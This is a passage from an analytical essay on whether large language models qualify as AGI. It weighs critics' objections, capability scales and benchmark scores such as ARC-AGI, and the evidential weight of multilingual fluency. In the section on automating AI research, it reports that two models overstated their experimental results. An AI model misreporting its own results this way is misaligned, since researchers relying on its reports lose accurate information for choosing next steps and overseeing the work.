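One objection is that the definition of AGI shifts. In a response printed in Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, Daniel Story notes that Chen and colleagues begin their comment by describing AGI as a system that can do almost all the cognitive tasks people can do. When critics say that some of these tasks require a body, Chen and colleagues accuse them of bias toward humans, although the definition was about humans from the start. Chen and colleagues could exclude physical tasks, as many definitions do, but they would then need a reason for each exclusion other than that LLMs can't do the task.

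Their answers about autonomy and learning raise the same issue. They compare LLMs to the Oracle of Delphi, who answered only when asked and might still count as intelligent. They also argue that it doesn't matter that LLMs learn from far more text than a child hears, because a chess master who took ten years to reach that level plays as well as one who took a year. This is convincing for a fixed skill such as chess, but less so for general intelligence if that includes coping with something new, because a system that needs ten years of practice has not coped with it in the meantime.

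Other critics reject the comparison between people and machines. Vannacci (2026), in *AI and the human mind*, a letter to Nature, argues that only people are black boxes. We don't fully know how the mind produces behaviour, and we formed the concept of intelligence by observing that behaviour. We do know that training optimised LLMs to predict tokens, and Vannacci considers this a sufficient explanation of what they do. On this view, establishing AGI would require behaviour that the known mechanism could not fully explain.

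No machine could meet this requirement, because a mechanism produces everything a machine does. People would fail it too if neuroscientists one day gave a complete account of the brain, but we would hardly conclude that nobody had been intelligent. Knowing a network's training objective also doesn't explain how it solves a particular problem, so Lindsey and colleagues had to trace Haiku's circuits to find out how it adds. Leon Bergen, who wrote the comment with three others, told Johnson that developers had built highly capable systems without understanding why they succeeded.

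The philosopher Tim Maudlin, also writing at Daily Nous, has a better version of the objection. In a grocery store, we can tell at a glance that something is a fruit. But if we learned that many people had spent years making imitation fruit, a glance would no longer be enough, even if the item looked the same. Developers have trained LLMs to produce the kind of text that people write. Human-sounding answers are therefore weaker evidence of intelligence in an LLM than in a person, and it isn't prejudice to take this into account.

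Maudlin's argument justifies inspecting LLMs further, but it doesn't establish what we will find. Just as a suspicious shopper can cut the fruit open, researchers can examine a model's internal states and test it on unfamiliar material. The results so far have been mixed. The argument also matters less when a task has a right answer that can't be imitated, such as proving a new theorem. A model can copy the style of a proof without proving anything, but a correct proof is valid regardless of who or what wrote it.

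Some commenters at Leiter Reports' *Do LLMs already have human-level intelligence?* argue that LLMs only interpolate, which means that they fill in gaps between examples from their training and cannot go beyond them. Another replies that this distinction is hard to apply to data with many dimensions. A simple calculation shows why. Suppose that we describe a sentence by 100 independent features, and that a new sentence has a 95% chance of falling within the range of the training data on each one. The chance that it falls within the range on all of them is

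0.95¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.6%,

so by this definition almost every new sentence requires extrapolation. The critics presumably mean something stronger, such as inventing a method unlike any in the training data. That is a reasonable thing to ask for, but the mathematical terms don't capture it.

Another commenter complains that LLMs have access to far more data, memory and energy than any person, and compares the comment's argument to firing a projectile from a huge cannon and announcing that we have achieved flight. This objection matters a great deal to anyone who, like Mitchell and the Krakauers, thinks of intelligence as doing more with less. If intelligence means what a system can do, the resources it uses are a separate question. *Turing cycles*, a blog post about the comment, doubts that there is a single thing to argue over. It describes human-level intelligence as a tangle of related abilities,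 so LLMs can have it in one sense and lack it in another.

### One system, several verdicts

Some researchers have tried to measure general intelligence on a scale rather than treat it as a yes-or-no question. In *Position*, Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2024) present Google DeepMind's scale, the Levels of AGI. It rates performance and generality separately and considers only what a system can do, so a system needs neither humanlike understanding nor consciousness to qualify. An "Emerging" system matches or somewhat outperforms an unskilled person. A "Competent" system performs at least as well as the median skilled adult, and an "Expert" system at least as well as the top tenth of skilled adults. To be a Competent AGI, a system must reach the Competent level on most cognitive tasks, including learning new skills.

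In September 2023, Morris and colleagues rated the leading chatbots as Emerging AGI, Competent at short essays and simple coding but not at mathematics or getting facts right. Their view partly reconciles the two sides of the dispute over the Noema essay. They agree with Agüera y Arcas and Norvig that generality is crucial, and with Marcus and Davis that a system that is often wrong isn't yet general enough to count.

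A comparison with skilled adults also sets a different standard for each task. A model's English writing, for example, has to match that of people fluent in English, not that of the average person in the world. A model that wrote passable Bengali could do better than someone who had never studied the language and still fall short of the median Bengali writer.

Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, use the well-educated adult as their standard. They start from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists developed by finding which abilities tend to go together when people take many different tests. They adapt such tests to AI systems and group them under ten broad abilities worth 10 points each, so a total of 100 would mean AGI.

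| Ability | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing and speech | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

GPT-5 scored 30 points higher than GPT-4. Ten of these points came from seeing and hearing, which the tested version of GPT-4 could not do, and 17 from reading and writing, mathematics and reasoning. Neither model scored any points for storing new long-term memories, a gap that Bubeck had named in 2023 and that remained two and a half years later.

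The choice of equal weights has odd consequences. A deaf person would lose most of the 10 points for hearing, and someone with severe amnesia would lose those for storing memories, but neither would lack general intelligence as a result. David Duffy, a commenter at Daily Nous, makes this point about LLMs, whose gaps remind him of the memory disorder Korsakoff's syndrome. The score is better understood as a measure of how completely a system matches the human profile. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) notes that it is also unclear from the definition whether it is enough for a system to perform when someone prompts it.

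GPT-4 shows how much depends on the definition:

| Definition or test | What it requires | Does GPT-4 meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| Agüera y Arcas and Norvig | Competence across topics, tasks, modalities and languages, and at new tasks | Yes |
| Bubeck, lowercase AGI | Ability to reason about almost any subject, use tools and interact with people | Yes |
| Two-player Turing test | Judges take it for a person about half the time | Yes, at 54%, though people got 67% |
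| Bubeck, capital letters | The same as lowercase AGI, with memory and learning | No |
| Morris and colleagues, Competent AGI | At least the level of the median skilled adult on most cognitive tasks | No, only Emerging |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | The abilities of a well-educated adult | No, 27 out of 100 |
| OpenAI's charter | High autonomy, and better performance than people at most economically valuable work | No |

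People could agree about every answer GPT-4 gave and still disagree about whether it is generally intelligent. Those who say it is mostly ask how many kinds of task it can attempt, while those who say it isn't also ask how well it performs and what it lacks.

The choice of definition can have financial consequences. Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence* reports that, under an October 2025 agreement between Microsoft and OpenAI, some of Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology depend on whether OpenAI has reached AGI. If OpenAI announces that it has, a panel of experts must verify the claim, and to do so the panel will first have to decide what to measure.

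Others would drop the single threshold for AGI. CHIA, a research centre at the University of Cambridge, describes an article in Science that proposes judging whether a system has the right mixture of strengths and weaknesses for a particular role. For example, a hospital choosing a model to translate for patients would need to know how often the model mistranslates a dose in Bengali, and it could not learn this from a score of 57 or from the label AGI.

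### Since GPT-4

In 2023, Marcus and Davis listed multiplication, planning and reading a whole book among the things LLMs could not do properly. Marcus also co-wrote *A Definition of AGI*, so its detailed scores are a fair way to check these examples. GPT-5 got full marks for arithmetic, planning and reading comprehension, including of long documents. None of the three examples can now serve as a general example of what LLMs cannot do, although the sample planning problem, a two-week trip to three cities, is fairly simple.

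The leading models rarely miscount in text, but Humanity's First Exam showed that they still miscount objects in pictures. Models still had trouble with family relationships in early 2025, when Claude rejected its own correct answer about third cousins. Marcus and Davis also mentioned driving, but the definitions of AGI by Morris and Hendrycks exclude physical skills, so being unable to drive would not disqualify a system.

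The complaint that has held up best is that LLMs make things up. Hendrycks and colleagues gave GPT-4 and GPT-5 zero out of four points for avoiding this. In *ChatGPT still isn't what it was cracked up to be*, written three years after ChatGPT's release, Marcus maintained that the recurring problems of LLMs are inherent to the technology. That now looks wrong about arithmetic. It could still be true of invented facts, but several of the faults on the original list turned out to be temporary, so a fault's persistence for a few years isn't strong evidence that it is permanent.

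Scores on tests of learning on the spot have risen even faster. ARC-AGI, a series of tests by the ARC Prize Foundation, is meant to be easy for people and hard for AI. In its first two versions, the test-taker sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. The puzzles are new, so knowledge of many subjects or languages helps little. *ARC-AGI-2* (2025) reports that OpenAI's o3 solved 3% of the second version in May 2025, and treats anything below 5% as noise. In November 2026, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 95.8%.

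The third version, ARC-AGI-3, tests interaction. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) describes hundreds of new environments in which a system has to explore, remember, plan and work out the goal. The benchmark compares the number of actions the system takes with the number people take, so trying everything is a poor strategy. When ARC-AGI-3 came out in March 2026, people could solve all the environments and the leading models scored under 1%. Zvi Mowshowitz reported that by November, Astra scored 70.3% on the standard setup and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79%. Astra scored 100% on a setup adapted to OpenAI's models.

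This is better evidence of general intelligence than a long list of skills, because it comes close to the learning that both Bubeck and his critics said was missing. The evidence is limited, though, because developers can practise on similar problems once a test is public, and what a model learns in one environment doesn't stay in its weights afterwards. A commenter at Leiter Reports also asked what exactly the "it" is when people ask whether an LLM is intelligent. Astra's results raise the same question, because they differed by 30 points between two runs with the same weights. If the software around a model can add that much, the test may be measuring the whole system rather than the LLM.

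A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, produced with AI, appeared in the same month. The hypothesis concerns the distribution of prime numbers and had gone unproven since 1859. Bubeck had used it as an example in his interview with Microsoft Research. In March 2023, he called the discovery of new mathematics a "very clear frontier" that GPT-4 had not crossed, and said there would be no ambiguity once a system did. By that standard, AI has now crossed it. The proof also seems to belong in Chen and colleagues' superhuman tier, which they had thought unnecessary for AGI.

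The proof refutes the claim that AI can only repeat what people already know, but it is less informative about breadth. A specialised program might prove a great theorem and be unable to do anything else, just as Deep Blue could only play chess, so a result of this kind is not enough by itself to establish general intelligence. Nor is it necessary, since almost no generally intelligent person could have proved the Riemann hypothesis.

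In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), the research group Epoch AI tested whether two models could invent a method of training AI systems, and compared the results with a recent human method that neither model had been exposed to. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's improvement and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, despite experiments costing thousands of dollars. Both overstated their results. Two newer models did better, but they had already been exposed to the human method and still didn't fully solve the task.

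Feedback is one likely reason for the contrast. A mathematician or a computer can check each step of a proof, whereas a researcher with a new training method has to decide which experiments are worth running and whether a small improvement is real. Epoch AI tested only one problem, and few human researchers would have invented that method either. But the overstated results are a familiar failure, and they matter more here than in a quiz because an agent that misjudges its own experiments will choose the next ones badly.

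Researchers have doubted that bigger versions of the same models would overcome such weaknesses. Fortune (2025) reports a survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence in which more than three quarters of respondents thought that "scaling up current approaches" was unlikely to produce AGI. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, also said that scaling up LLMs was unlikely to produce human-level AI.

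This doesn't contradict the 2022 survey, in which a majority saw recent models as a significant step toward AGI, because the remaining steps may still require different methods. The later survey is also hard to check against events, since much of the progress since then has come from reinforcement learning and from giving models time to reason, and people can reasonably disagree about whether these were "current approaches" in early 2025. The survey is better evidence of what researchers expected from larger models than of whether the systems of late 2026 are AGI.

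### How much the languages add

Agüera y Arcas and Norvig treat languages as one of five kinds of generality, but the score by Hendrycks and colleagues gives no points for knowing several languages. English is the only language it mentions, with three points for usage such as spelling and punctuation. GPT-5 would still score 57 if it lost every language except English. That seems reasonable, since speaking only Bengali doesn't make a person less generally intelligent than an interpreter.

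Speaking many languages isn't enough for general intelligence either. The Noema essay itself gives SYSTRAN, an early translation program, as an example of a narrow system. Google Translate became more useful with each added language, but nobody thought it was becoming AGI. Adding a language to a translator extends one skill to more material, much as teaching a chess program more openings does.

The number of language pairs can make this skill look broader than it is. Forty languages form 40 × 39 / 2 = 780 pairs, but a model that connects each language to a shared set of concepts, or even just to English, may need to learn as few as 39 connections. The other 741 pairs follow from them. Translating between two languages without example translations is therefore real generalization, but success on all 741 pairs is a single achievement. The experiments on Haiku and other models suggest that LLMs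 connect languages in something like this way.

In his interview, Bubeck made a claim of the stronger kind, that one of Google's models could not translate at 8 billion parameters and suddenly could at about 60 billion. This fits the results for Bengali, but the 8-billion-parameter model in the PaLM family could already translate fairly well from French and Spanish. Translation did not appear at the same size for every language, so its appearance gives little support to the idea that intelligence arrived with it.

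We can estimate how much the evidence from languages should change anyone's mind. The odds that a system is generally intelligent, after we learn some fact E about it, are

new odds = old odds × P(E | general) / P(E | not general),

where the two probabilities say how likely E would be if the system were generally intelligent and if it were not. Suppose that E is fluency in Bengali, and that the model trained on a large part of the multilingual web. A general system would very probably be fluent, say with a probability of 0.95. But a system that only recombined its training text would probably be fluent too, say with a probability of 0.9. Starting from even odds, the chance that the system is general rises from 50% to about 51%.

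A model's abilities in forty languages are not independent pieces of evidence, because they share one cause. A model that trained on the web and speaks Bengali is likely to speak Hindi as well. Repeating the calculation for each language as though the results were independent would wrongly raise the chance to about 90%. Chen and colleagues are right that evidence adds up, but each new result adds to it only to the extent that the result could have turned out differently.

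Some results about languages could easily have turned out differently. If a model that only recombined text had a one in five chance of solving a set of unfamiliar linguistics puzzles, and a generally intelligent one had a three in five chance, then solving them would raise the probability that a model is generally intelligent from 50% to 75%. These figures are also invented, but the difference between the two cases is real. The models' near-equal exam scores in Yoruba and English are evidence of a strength somewhere between the two.

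The puzzles are informative because the solver has to work out unfamiliar rules. ARC-AGI-3 also tests this ability, but without any words. Claude's gold-medal score would have been just as informative if Claude had spoken only English.
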